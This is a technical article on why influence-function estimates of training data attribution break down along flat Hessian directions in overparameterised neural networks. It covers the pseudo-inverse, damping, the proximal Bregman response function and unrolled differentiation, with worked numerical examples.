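# Limits of influence-function estimates in overparameterised neural networks

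## What are influence functions and flat directions?

Training data attribution estimates how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. The central question is what the trained model would do differently if example k had been absent. Developers use attribution to find mislabelled data, decide which data to keep or pay for, and trace a puzzling output back to the examples behind it. Influence functions are a classical way to estimate the effect of removing an example. They use a gradient and a matrix of second derivatives, both computed from the finished model, and require no further training.

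The classical derivation of the influence-function estimate assumes that the training data fully determine the model's weights. Modern neural networks often have more weights than the data can determine, so the weights can move in many directions without changing the fit to the training data. These are called flat directions, and the derivation does not hold along them.

### The counterfactual question and its cost

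A neural network's weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss, a measure of error averaged over the N training examples. The direct way to find the effect of one example is to delete it, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for every example takes N further training runs, which is impractical for any model that takes a lot of compute to train once.

Even for a small model, measuring the effect of deleting each of N examples takes more than N training runs. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data give two different models, and the difference between them can easily be larger than the effect of deleting one example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* using UCI Concrete, a standard dataset of 1,030 concrete mixes in which a model predicts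 the strength of each mix from eight numbers. They deleted single examples, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions of an attribution method. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds, so the effect was present but hidden by noise. At a hundred runs per deletion, covering all 1,030 examples would take 103,000 training runs of 580 steps each.

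### The response

Attribution methods avoid retraining by making the deletion gradual. Write the training loss as L(θ) = (1/N)·Σ ℓ_i(θ), where θ is the list of weights and ℓ_i is the loss on example i. Now train on the weighted loss

L − ε·ℓ_k

instead. At ε = 0 example k counts in full. At ε = 1/N its term cancels and the example is gone. (The remaining terms still carry the factor 1/N where an average over N − 1 examples would have 1/(N − 1), but a constant factor does not move the minimum.) Let θ(ε) be the final weights that training produces with this loss, with all the randomness held fixed. The response r is the derivative of θ(ε) with respect to ε at ε = 0. It is a vector with one entry per weight, and it gives the direction and speed at which the trained weights begin to move as example k loses weight.

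Usually nobody cares about the weights themselves. The quantity of interest is some measurement m, such as the model's output on one query or its loss there. To first order, removing example k changes the measurement by

(1/N)·∇m·r,

where ∇m is the gradient of the measurement with respect to the weights and the dot is the inner product. A positive value means that the measurement would have been higher without the example.

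This definition applies whether training stopped early or reached a minimum. Unrolled differentiation can compute r by applying the chain rule through every step of the actual run. Under a strong assumption about where training ends, r reduces to the influence function.

### The classical formula

Suppose that the loss is strictly convex, a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training finds that point. Suppose also that H, the Hessian, has an inverse there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and for a direction v of unit length the number vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. At the minimum of the weighted loss the gradient vanishes:

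∇L(θ(ε)) − ε·∇ℓ_k(θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that derivative is H·r − ∇ℓ_k. Hence

r_IF = H⁻¹·∇ℓ_k.

At the minimum, the loss gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. If example k counts for less, the parameters shift until the gradients balance again. They shift a lot in directions where the loss curves gently and only a little where it curves sharply.

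A model with one weight illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts y = w·x, and its loss on each example is ½(wx − y)². For the four examples (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 6), the best weight is w = 2. The Hessian is a single number, the average of x², which is 2.5.

| Example removed | ∇ℓ_k | r_IF | Predicted change in w | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
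| (2, 6) | −4 | −1.6 | −0.40 | −0.67 |

For the query x = 3, the measurement is m = 3w, with gradient 3, so removing (1, 1) should raise the output from 6 to 6.3. Retraining gives 6.33. The estimate for (2, 6) is much worse because the formula keeps H fixed when an example is removed, and (2, 6) supplies 1.0 of the 2.5 units of curvature. With thousands of examples, each typically supplies a tiny share of the curvature, so this error shrinks. Flat directions don't cause the error, since a bowl-shaped loss has none.

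Influence functions come from robust statistics. In 1974 Frank Hampel published a paper on the influence curve, which measures how far a single observation can move an estimate. R. Dennis Cook's work from 1977 onwards made deleting single observations a routine check on linear regressions. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the formula to deep learning in 2017, using iterative solvers to apply the inverse Hessian without constructing the matrix. By 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues had used an approximate version on language models with 52 billion parameters.

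Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the derivation doesn't need a convex loss, in response to the common objection that neural networks have non-convex losses. The same steps work at any strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian, and the formula then gives the movement of that particular minimum. This seems right, but the difficulty is then whether the Hessian is invertible.

### A loss with a flat direction

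A model with two weights, a and b, outputs their product ab and is trained on one example with target 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) fit the example perfectly, as do (2, ½), (4, ¼) and every other point on the curve ab = 1. Training stops somewhere on this curve of minima.

At (2, ½) the Hessian H has rows (¼, 1) and (1, 4). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along two perpendicular directions, 4.25 along (½, 2) and 0 along (2, −½). The second direction is flat and is tangent to the curve of perfect fits. A step along it to (2 + 2t, ½ − ½t) changes the product to 1 − t² and the loss to ½t⁴, which has no second-order term. Because H has a zero eigenvalue, it has no inverse, and the classical formula in the form above is undefined.

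In general, the flat directions are the vectors v with H·v = 0, which make up the null space of H. The curved directions are the vectors that H can produce as outputs, which make up its column space. Because H is symmetric, the two spaces are perpendicular and together span weight space, so any response is the sum of a curved part and a flat part, called the flat component, r_NS.

Products like ab occur in real networks. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights going out leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. A network with more weights than data has flat directions even without this kind of symmetry.

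### Counting flat directions

Let f_i be the network's output on example i, a single number, and let the loss be a convex function of that output. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, use a standard decomposition of the Hessian, which follows from differentiating the loss twice with the chain rule:

H = (1/N)·Σ ℓ″_i·∇f_i·∇f_iᵀ + (1/N)·Σ ℓ′_i·∇²f_i.

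Here ℓ′_i and ℓ″_i are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. For the loss ½(f − y)², the first derivative is the residual (the output minus the target) and the second is 1. The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. The second sum adds up the curvature of the network's output, with each example weighted by its residual.

The rank of G (the number of independent curved directions) is at most N. Each term of G maps a vector v to a multiple of ∇f_i, so G·v is always a combination of the N gradients ∇f_1, …, ∇f_N. If v is perpendicular to all N gradients, G·v = 0. A network with P weights has at least P − N independent directions of this kind, and moving the weights along any of them changes no training output to first order.

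The smallest network that Mlodozeniec and colleagues train on UCI Concrete has 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. They chose it because its exact Hessian is still small enough to invert numerically. Counting weights and biases:

- first hidden layer: 8 × 64 + 64 = 576
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160
- output: 64 + 1 = 65

The network has 4,801 parameters, and the dataset has 1,030 rows. At least 3,771 directions, nearly four-fifths of the dimensions of the weight space, are therefore flat for G. Holding back some rows for testing raises this minimum.

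With C outputs per example, the same argument limits the rank to N·C. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 168 million parameters, including embeddings, on 3 billion tokens (the word fragments it reads and predicts). Its vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so each prediction has 8,192 outputs and N·C is about 25 trillion, far more than the number of parameters. The rank limit therefore does not guarantee that the model has any flat directions. If it has any, they come from redundancy in the data or the architecture, and finding them requires measurement.

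### Why the zeros become small numbers

G and H do not in general have the same null space. The second sum in the decomposition vanishes when every residual is zero. Otherwise it does not vanish, and its effect is not confined to the span of the N gradients. It can add or subtract a little curvature in all of the directions that G leaves flat, since a network's output can curve upward or downward.

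Sagun and colleagues argue that the addition should be small if the residuals are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the output, because positive and negative contributions then cancel in the average and G alone is a fair approximation to H. This is a condition the trained network has to meet, not a theorem. The cancellation is also incomplete, since they still found negative eigenvalues of H at the end of training, when progress had visibly stopped, though these were much smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones.

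Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, changes both the minima and the curvature. Adding (λ/2)(a² + b²) with λ = 0.01 to the loss ½(ab − 1)² reduces the curve of minima to two balanced points. At the positive one, a = b ≈ 0.995, so ab = 0.99 and the residual is −0.01. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02, with the smaller one in the direction (1, −1), where G still has exactly zero curvature. Half of the 0.02 comes from the penalty and half from the residual term. Most practical training uses weight decay, including the Concrete experiments, which set it to 10⁻⁵. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the Hessian at the end of training will generally have some negative eigenvalues unless it includes the penalty. This is because the weights are at a minimum of the penalised loss, not of the data loss.

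Then there is the plain fact that training stops near a minimum and not on it. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, model the bottom of the loss as a valley whose walls vary in steepness from place to place:

L = L* + ½·Σ θ_i²·λ_i(position along the valley).

Here L* is the loss on the valley floor, the θ_i are distances up the walls and the λ_i are the walls' curvatures. On the floor, every θ_i is zero and the valley directions are exactly flat. Slightly up the wall, the curvature along the valley is ½·Σ θ_i² λ_i″, where λ_i″ is the second derivative of λ_i along the valley. This curvature can have either sign. Both its size and the height of the loss above the floor shrink with the square of the distance to the floor. This fits their measurements, in which the training loss and the sum of the negative eigenvalues lay almost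 on a straight line through the origin.

They also checked that the valley extends beyond the area around a single solution. They projected successive states from the training paths of two image classifiers onto nearby low-loss points, then joined neighbouring points with straight lines. This gave 2,700 points for one network and 4,020 for the other. After the first few epochs, the training loss stayed close to zero along the whole chain, so the flat directions at one solution lead to other solutions.

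Exact symmetries are the exception to this. Without weight decay, rescaling a rectified linear unit leaves the loss unchanged whatever the residuals are, so at a minimum of the loss, H has exactly zero curvature in that direction. The Concrete network has no such rescaling because it uses a smooth activation function.

### Measured spectra

Sagun and colleagues computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for a network of about 5,000 parameters, before and after training. Most were near zero, and a few were much larger. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on data generated in k clusters, one per class, for k from 2 to 50. The number of large eigenvalues exactly matched the number of classes. They conjectured, based on experiments and a heuristic argument, that a bigger network trained on the same data has more eigenvalues near zero but the same large ones. The loss is then nearly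 flat in more directions than you would expect from comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples, because examples in one tight cluster have nearly the same gradient, so N examples can act like k.

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained 75 image classifiers, varying the network width and the number of classes, until each fitted all its training images. They then estimated the share of weight directions along which a step of 1% of the weights' length barely changes the outputs. This share grew with width and shrank with the number of classes at every tolerance they tried.

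The Hessian here belongs to a loss that compares the network's outputs with its own earlier outputs on 512 training images, so it describes the flatness of the network's function on those images, not of the training loss. With so few images, much of the trend follows from the number of parameters relative to the number of outputs. The widest network on 7 classes has 2,673,703 parameters and only 3,584 outputs to keep fixed, so at least 99.8% of its directions must be flat. For the narrowest network on 100 classes, which has 81,748 parameters and 51,200 outputs, at least 37% must be flat.

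In language models, where counting gives no guarantee, flat directions are harder to separate from curved ones. Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectra of H and G in their model with Lanczos quadrature, a method that recovers the distribution of eigenvalues from repeated products of the matrix with random vectors. They resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often has a head of large eigenvalues, whose size depends on the vocabulary and which comes mostly from the final layer that scores each token. The smaller eigenvalues form a power-law tail, which was the same at every batch size they tried. Because a power law has no step, no level within the measured range separates curved directions from flat ones, so "flat" for this model means "below a chosen cutoff".

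The same experiments also test how far from a checkpoint its curvature matrix remains useful. Meterez and colleagues trained on a quadratic built from G at a checkpoint instead of on the true loss. At batch size 64, starting 90% of the way through training, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for the next 8.4% of the token budget. Starting halfway through training, it failed almost immediately. Curvature is a decent guide to the loss late in training, which is when influence functions use it.

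*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) extends such estimates to open language models of up to 100 billion parameters. It approximates each product with the Hessian using the difference between two gradients, which takes roughly as much computation as the gradients themselves. The typical error is about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in large-scale training. Meterez and colleagues add that runs of this kind use only 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, which resolves the small eigenvalues poorly. An eigenvalue below the error could be zero or merely small, and these methods cannot distinguish the two in models of this size.

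## Why does the classical formula leave flat directions out?

The derivation of H⁻¹·∇ℓ_k relies on the implicit function theorem. The theorem concerns an equation F(ε, θ) = 0 with a known solution θ* at ε = 0, where F has as many components as θ. If the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ is invertible at θ*, then each small ε has exactly one solution near θ*, and that solution changes smoothly with ε. In attribution, F is the gradient of the weighted loss, ∇L − ε·∇ℓ_k, and the matrix is the Hessian. A flat direction makes the Hessian singular (not invertible), so the theorem does not apply.

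Differentiating the minimum condition along any smooth path of minima still gives H·r = ∇ℓ_k. But when H is singular, this equation has either infinitely many solutions or none.

### Infinitely many solutions, or none

Take the model with output ab again, but train it on two examples with the same input and the targets 0 and 2. The best output is 1, so training stops on the curve ab = 1, say at (2, ½). The two residuals cancel in the average, so the Hessian is the same as before, with curvature 4.25 along (½, 2) and 0 along (2, −½). Now reduce the weight of the example with target 2. Its gradient is −(½, 2), and H·r = ∇ℓ_k comes down to one equation for the two entries of r:

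½·r_a + 2·r_b = −1.

The output has to fall at rate 1. The response (−2, 0) achieves this by lowering a alone, and (0, −½) by lowering b alone. The two responses differ by a multiple of the flat direction. In general, if r solves the equation, then so does r + v for every v in the null space, because H·v = 0. The minimum condition therefore determines the curved component of the response but not the flat component.

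The equation has no solution when ∇ℓ_k has a component along a flat direction, since H·r always lies in the column space of H. Suppose that L = ½x² + ¼y⁴ and that ℓ_k has a slope of 0.001 along y. At the minimum (0, 0), L has zero curvature along y. The minimum of the weighted loss satisfies y³ = 0.001·ε, so y = 0.1·ε^(1/3). This minimum moves continuously with ε, but its rate of movement at ε = 0 is infinite. If L were perfectly flat in y, the weighted loss would have no minimum, and the weights would keep moving along y for as long as training continued.

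This second case cannot occur with the Gauss-Newton matrix G. For squared error, ∇ℓ_k is the residual times ∇f_k, and ∇f_k is one of the gradients that span the column space of G. It can occur with the full Hessian, whose residual term can change the null space. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore have to assume that ∇ℓ_k has no flat part when they prove that unrolled differentiation converges.

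### Convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient

Whether the classical formula works depends on the curvature at the point where training ends, not on whether the loss is convex. The function ¼y⁴ is strictly convex with a single minimum, but the formula fails there because the curvature is zero. The double well ¼(y² − 1)² is not convex, but its curvature is 2 at both minima, so the formula correctly gives the first-order movement of whichever minimum the weights occupy.

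Mlodozeniec and colleagues are right that the loss need not be convex, but a strict local minimum is enough only if the Hessian there is invertible. In the lemma that sums up their argument, they mention only strict convexity. The function ¼y⁴ is strictly convex, yet its second derivative is zero at its minimum. The correct condition is a local minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

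Even then, in the double well, retraining after deleting an example could end in the other well, and nothing computed at the first well would show this.

### The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest response

The pseudo-inverse H⁺ divides by the curvature in curved directions and returns zero in flat ones. In the ab example, it gives −(½, 2)/4.25, or about (−0.12, −0.47). This is the shortest solution to the equation, because adding a flat component would make it longer. If the equation has no solution, H⁺ drops the flat part of ∇ℓ_k and solves for the rest.

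Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025), in *TLXML*, give a geometric defence of this choice. They study meta-learning, in which training on many small tasks produces a model that adapts quickly to a new one, and they want to know how much each training task contributed. They point out that with enough parameters the minima form a surface, both before and after the change in weighting, and that the position along the surface depends on the starting point and the learning algorithm. They explicitly set this dependence aside. Multiplying H·r = ∇ℓ_k by H⁺ gives

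H⁺H·r = H⁺·∇ℓ_k,

and H⁺H is the projection that removes flat components. So if the weights follow a smooth path of minima, the pseudo-inverse gives the curved part of the true response exactly, whatever the flat part happens to be. It makes no claim that the flat part is zero.

They argue that the flat part can be ignored because, where the Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix (which equals G for their loss), moving in a flat direction doesn't change the model's output distribution on the data. This holds to first order for the training data, but the model's output on a query outside that data may well change.

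The shortest response also depends on the choice of coordinates. The same model can be written as 4αb, with α = a/4. This leaves the function and its minima unchanged, but the pseudo-inverse in the new coordinates, translated back, gives (−1, −0.25) instead of (−0.12, −0.47). Both responses lower the output at rate 1, and they differ only along a flat direction. An ordinary inverse, by contrast, gives the same movement at a minimum in any coordinates. Gradient descent also depends on coordinates, so the pseudo-inverse could still match what training does, but showing that would require a separate argument about training.

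In practice, the pseudo-inverse makes scores more stable. Mitsuka and colleagues trained a network of 1,285 parameters until it overfitted 128 image-classification tasks, then used each training task as a test task as well. A sensible method should rank the identical training task first, at rank 0. With the ordinary inverse, the average rank was 12.6, with a standard deviation of 18.9. The Hessian had many eigenvalues near zero and 92 below zero. Setting the negative ones to zero and inverting only the 1,193 positive ones gave rank 0 every time, as did keeping only the largest 64. The ranking was slightly worse with 32 eigenvalues, and the average rank rose to 2.0 with 16 and 8.6 with 8.

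This test favours any matrix without negative eigenvalues. With such a matrix, a task's score against itself is a squared length and can't be negative, whereas a negative eigenvalue can make a task look harmful to an identical copy of itself. The test also doesn't retrain the model, so it can't show whether the discarded directions matter to the real response. A direction of negative curvature means that training had not reached a minimum, which is different from the direction being flat.

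### Damping turns a small leak into a large one

Damping replaces H with H + λI for a small positive λ. In a direction with curvature κ, where ∇ℓ_k has a part of size g, the response becomes

g/(κ + λ).

Damping changes little when κ is much larger than λ. In a flat direction, the response is g/λ. This is zero if g is exactly zero, the same as with the pseudo-inverse, but if g is 0.001 and λ is 0.00001, it is 100. The table shows the response for g = 0.001 at four curvatures.

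| Curvature | Pseudo-inverse | Damping 0.00001 | Damping 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

The pseudo-inverse jumps from 100 to 0 as the curvature reaches zero, so misjudging which eigenvalues are zero can completely change a score. Damping avoids this jump, but λ then almost entirely determines the result in the weak directions.

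Damping can also change the ranking of examples. Suppose one example has g = 0.001 along a direction of curvature 0.00001, another has g = 1 along a direction of curvature 1, and the query gradient has size 1 in both directions. With damping λ = 0.00001, the first example scores 50 times as high as the second. With λ = 0.001 the two are about equal, and with λ = 0.1 the second scores about 90 times as high as the first. As λ grows further, the curvature stops mattering, and the score becomes proportional to the inner product of the example's gradient and the query gradient.

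With G computed exactly, ∇ℓ_k has no component along the flat directions. Such a component can come from using H instead of G, from rounding, or from approximations to G that drop parts of the matrix or use only some of the training data. If that subset leaves out example k, ∇ℓ_k may not lie in the column space of the estimated matrix. A component along a flat direction affects the score only if the query gradient also has a component in that direction.

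Some solvers add damping of their own. LiSSA, one of the iterative solvers Koh and Liang used, approximates the inverse as a sum of J terms. Along a direction with no curvature, the sum is J/σ, where σ is a constant that keeps the series from diverging. Damping by σ/J would give the same result. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) mention this bias as one source of error in such solvers. With 5,000 terms and σ = 10, the lowest σ they tried, the solver's own damping is 0.002, twice the 0.001 they set by hand in most of their experiments.

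The training objective justifies damping in one case, when training uses weight decay with coefficient λ. Adding λI to the Hessian of the data loss then gives the Hessian of the loss that training minimises. Mlodozeniec and colleagues set their damping this way. If this combined Hessian is positive definite, the implicit function theorem applies and determines the whole response, including along directions that are flat for the data loss.

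However, the result describes a minimum that training approaches extremely slowly. The learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9 give an effective step size of about 0.3. Along a direction whose only curvature comes from the weight decay of 10⁻⁵, the weights need around 1/(0.3 × 10⁻⁵), or 330,000, steps to settle, but the runs on the Concrete data lasted only 580 steps.

### What a damped influence function answers

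Bae and colleagues ask which question the damped formula would answer exactly. Let θˢ be the weights at the end of training, whether or not training reached a minimum. They replace the training loss with an objective for which θˢ is the minimum by construction:

(1/N)·Σ D_i(f_i(θ), f_i(θˢ)) − ε·ℓ_k(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θˢ‖².

D_i is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss on example i exceeds its own tangent line at the trained model's output yˢ:

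D_i(y, yˢ) = ℓ_i(y) − ℓ_i(yˢ) − ℓ′_i(yˢ)·(y − yˢ).

For the loss ½(y − t)², where t is the target, this is ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on t. The first term therefore penalises any change in the predictions on the training data. The second raises the loss on example k, and the third penalises distance from the trained weights. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the weights that minimise the whole expression for each ε.

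At ε = 0 the first and third terms are both zero at θˢ and never negative, provided that the loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. So θˢ is a minimum even if training stopped early. The slope of each D_i is zero there, which removes the residual term from the second derivative, and the Hessian of the new objective is exactly G + λI. Its eigenvalues are all at least λ. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, presents this invertibility as the last condition that the implicit function theorem needs. The theorem gives

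dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹·∇ℓ_k,

the damped influence function. For this reason *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as an exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation. Exactness applies to the derivative at ε = 0. Deleting a whole example still takes a step of finite size.

Along a flat direction of G, the first term of the PBRF's objective has no slope or curvature at θˢ, and the example's gradient has no component. Only the distance penalty remains, and it keeps the weights where they are. The PBRF's flat component is therefore zero, to first order, because of a penalty that ordinary training doesn't contain. The closest practical equivalent is early stopping, which Bae and colleagues note acts much like such a penalty on a quadratic loss, so the damped formula can be thought of as the effect of a few more steps of gradient descent from the trained weights.

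People have applied this version of influence functions to the largest models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which covers models with 52 billion parameters, starts by noting that a singular H leaves no unique response, and uses G + λI because it targets the PBRF.

### How far that question is from retraining

To compare the damped formula with deletion and retraining, Bae and colleagues split the difference into five parts. Each part compares two neighbouring stages on the way from retraining to the formula:

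- Warm-start gap: retraining from the original starting weights (a cold start) against continuing from the trained weights (a warm start), both without the example.
- Proximity gap: a warm start with and without the penalty on distance from the trained weights.
- Non-convergence gap: the real training loss against the Bregman objective, for which the trained weights are already a minimum.
- Linearisation error: the PBRF against its first-order approximation.
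- Solver error: the exact solution of the linear equation against the output of LiSSA.

They trained each network, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and measured each part as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The cold start used the same starting weights and, for the length of the original run, the same order of data. The table gives the average sizes for five of their settings.

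| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

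Logistic regression with weight decay has a strictly convex loss, and every part of the difference vanishes. In the neural networks, almost all of the difference comes from the first three parts. For the transformer, which was trained for only 10 epochs because it soon overfitted, non-convergence is the largest part. The paper treats non-convergence as a nuisance in retraining, not a fault of influence functions, because further training also improves the fit to all the other examples. The sizes of the differences aren't comparable across models, since the models have different kinds of output.

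Flat directions matter mainly through the warm-start gap. On a quadratic loss with many minima, gradient descent stops at the minimum nearest to its starting point. Cold and warm starts begin at different weights, so they generally reach different minima, even when both minima fit the remaining data equally well. A formula computed at the trained weights does not take the original starting point as an input.

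The warm-start gap doesn't measure the flat component, though. The distances are between outputs on the training data, which a small movement in a flat direction hardly changes. A large flat component could therefore barely affect these distances and still change the output on a new query. The gap also includes effects unrelated to flatness, such as two runs ending in separate valleys.

The damped formula predicts the PBRF well. On five networks trained on handwritten digits, its estimated changes in test loss correlated with those under the PBRF at 0.81 to 0.99. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 for warm-start retraining and from −0.55 to 0.45 for cold-start retraining. Rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, falling to 0.52 for one network.

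More damping made the solver and the linear approximation more accurate but widened the proximity gap, so the formula became worse at predicting the result of retraining even though it better estimated the quantity it approximates. Stronger weight decay in training reduced all five parts, which is consistent with the loss having fewer flat directions. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

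Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues still want to predict the effect of retraining, and attribute much of the poor agreement to the randomness of single runs. Noise probably explains much of why cold-start correlations are low. But it doesn't show that the PBRF and the average retrained model agree, because averaging over runs doesn't remove a systematic movement along flat directions. The PBRF may be all a developer needs to sort out bad labels. It is a substitute when the claim is about what the model would have done without an example, and its component along flat directions is zero by design.

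### Are influence functions the best map between weight distributions?

The original question has one more defence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the final weights as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution, whose probability density is proportional to

exp(−β·(L − ε·ℓ_k)).

As the inverse temperature β grows, the probability concentrates where the weighted loss is lowest. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent with added noise, has this distribution as its long-run limit, and they argue that ordinary training resembles it. To turn draws from the distribution at ε = 0 into draws from the one with example k down-weighted, they consider maps that move each set of weights from θ to θ + ε·r(θ). They show in Theorem 3 that, at low temperature and for small ε, no such map does better than one where r equals the influence function H⁺·∇ℓ_k on the set of minima.

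"Better" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They divide it by β and let β go to infinity. What remains is the average weighted loss after the step, minus the lowest weighted loss available anywhere. The first part of this that depends on r is ε² times the average, over the set of minima, of

½·rᵀHr − rᵀ∇ℓ_k.

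Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives H·r = ∇ℓ_k again, with all of its solutions. If the flat directions are exactly the directions along the set of minima, then ∇ℓ_k has no flat component, because the theorem assumes that ℓ_k is constant on this set. The value of the expression then doesn't depend on the flat component of r, because adding a flat vector v to r changes neither the first term (H·v = 0) nor the second (vᵀ∇ℓ_k = 0).

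The proof does not account for this tie. It assumes that any map other than the influence function is worse by some positive amount Δ at order ε², and concludes that the influence function is better whenever |ε| is below Δ divided by a constant. If a map differs from the influence function only along flat directions, Δ is zero, so no ε meets this condition. Higher-order terms then determine which map is better, and it may not be the influence function.

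A small model shows that they do. Let the output be a² + b², with the targets 0 and 2. The best output is again 1, so the minima form the unit circle, with curvature 4 outwards and 0 along the circle. Down-weighting the example with target 0 should raise the output to 1/(1 − ε), which is 1 + ε + ε² + …. The influence function moves each point straight outwards at rate ½. If each point also moves along the circle's tangent at rate s, the output becomes

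1 + ε + ε²·(¼ + s²).

With s = 0 this misses the best output by about ¾·ε². With s = √¾, about 0.87, the ε² terms match and the miss is only of order ε³. At ε = 0.1 the best output is 1.1111, the influence function gives 1.1025, and the map with the sideways movement gives 1.1100. The excess loss grows with the square of the miss, so the influence function's is about 60 times larger. The same ordering holds for every small ε other than zero, which contradicts the theorem as stated. (The theorem also requires bounded derivatives, but one can alter the loss far from the circle to satisfy this without affecting the comparison.)

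The sideways movement helps here only because a straight step along the tangent leaves the circle slightly, and a clockwise step helps as much as an anticlockwise one. This shows that the criterion gives no reason to set the flat component to zero, but it isn't evidence that trained weights circle around. If the weights are spread evenly around the circle, rotating them all by the same angle leaves their distribution unchanged, so comparing distributions can't detect the rotation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that the criterion doesn't depend on the coordinates. The pseudo-inverse does depend on them, as rewriting ab as 4αb showed, so the criterion can't single it out.

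A weaker form of the theorem still holds. Up to order ε², influence functions are among the best maps of this kind, as is every map with the same curved part.

Under the same assumptions, the low-temperature distribution can also move a long way along the flat directions. The best step along the curved directions from a given minimum lowers the weighted loss by an extra ½·ε²·∇ℓ_kᵀH⁺∇ℓ_k. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that this quantity generally varies along the set of minima. Where it does, the minima are no longer equally deep, and as the temperature goes to zero the probability collects at the deepest ones, however small ε is. A derivative at ε = 0 can't describe this finite jump. The jump assumes that the weights have had unlimited time to move throughout the set of minima. A real training run starts at one point and stops after a fixed number of steps, so its movement along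 the flat directions depends on the path those steps take.

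## What does training do along flat directions?

The pseudo-inverse sets the flat component of the response to zero, and damping penalises it with a constant that was not used in training. Unrolled differentiation computes the flat component by following the effect of down-weighting example k through every step of the run. In curved directions, the effects of early steps die away and the response settles at the influence function, whereas in flat directions the effects accumulate.

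### The response recursion

At step t, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a batch of B examples and moves the weights against their average gradient:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/B)·Σ ∇ℓ_i(θₜ),

where ηₜ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the batch. To down-weight example k, multiply its gradient by 1 − Nε whenever it appears in a batch, and leave the starting weights and the batches as they were. Differentiating the update with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

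rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜ·Hₜ)·rₜ + ηₜ·(N/B)·∇ℓ_k(θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss. The last term appears only when example k is in the batch. The recursion starts from r₀ = 0, since the starting weights do not depend on ε. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the factor 1 − ε, which removes the N from the last term. The N has to be there if ε = 1/N is to mean deletion.)

The first term carries the existing displacement of the weights through one more step, and the second adds a new push from example k. The one-weight model w·x from the four-example table shows both terms. Train it from w = 0 on all four examples at once, with learning rate 0.1. The curvature is 2.5, so each step keeps three-quarters of the old response and adds 0.1·(w − 1), the push from example (1, 1). The response is −0.1 after one step and −0.125 after two, because w is still below 1 and training on the example raises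 it. Later w passes 1 and the push changes sign. After 30 steps the response is 0.3985, close to the influence function's 0.4, and the early negative pushes have almost no remaining effect.

A program can update r alongside the weights, without storing past steps or constructing a Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do this with forward-mode automatic differentiation. Memory use does not grow with the length of the run, but each example or group of examples to be deleted needs its own r, and an optimiser with momentum also needs the derivative of its internal state. SOURCE and MAGIC are two other methods built on unrolling.

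Example k appears in a fraction B/N of the batches on average, so its average push per step is ηₜ·∇ℓ_k. Now measure time t by the sum of the learning rates so far. When the learning rates are small, the noise from the batches averages out, and the weights and the response follow

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),  dr/dt = −H(θ)·r + ∇ℓ_k(θ).

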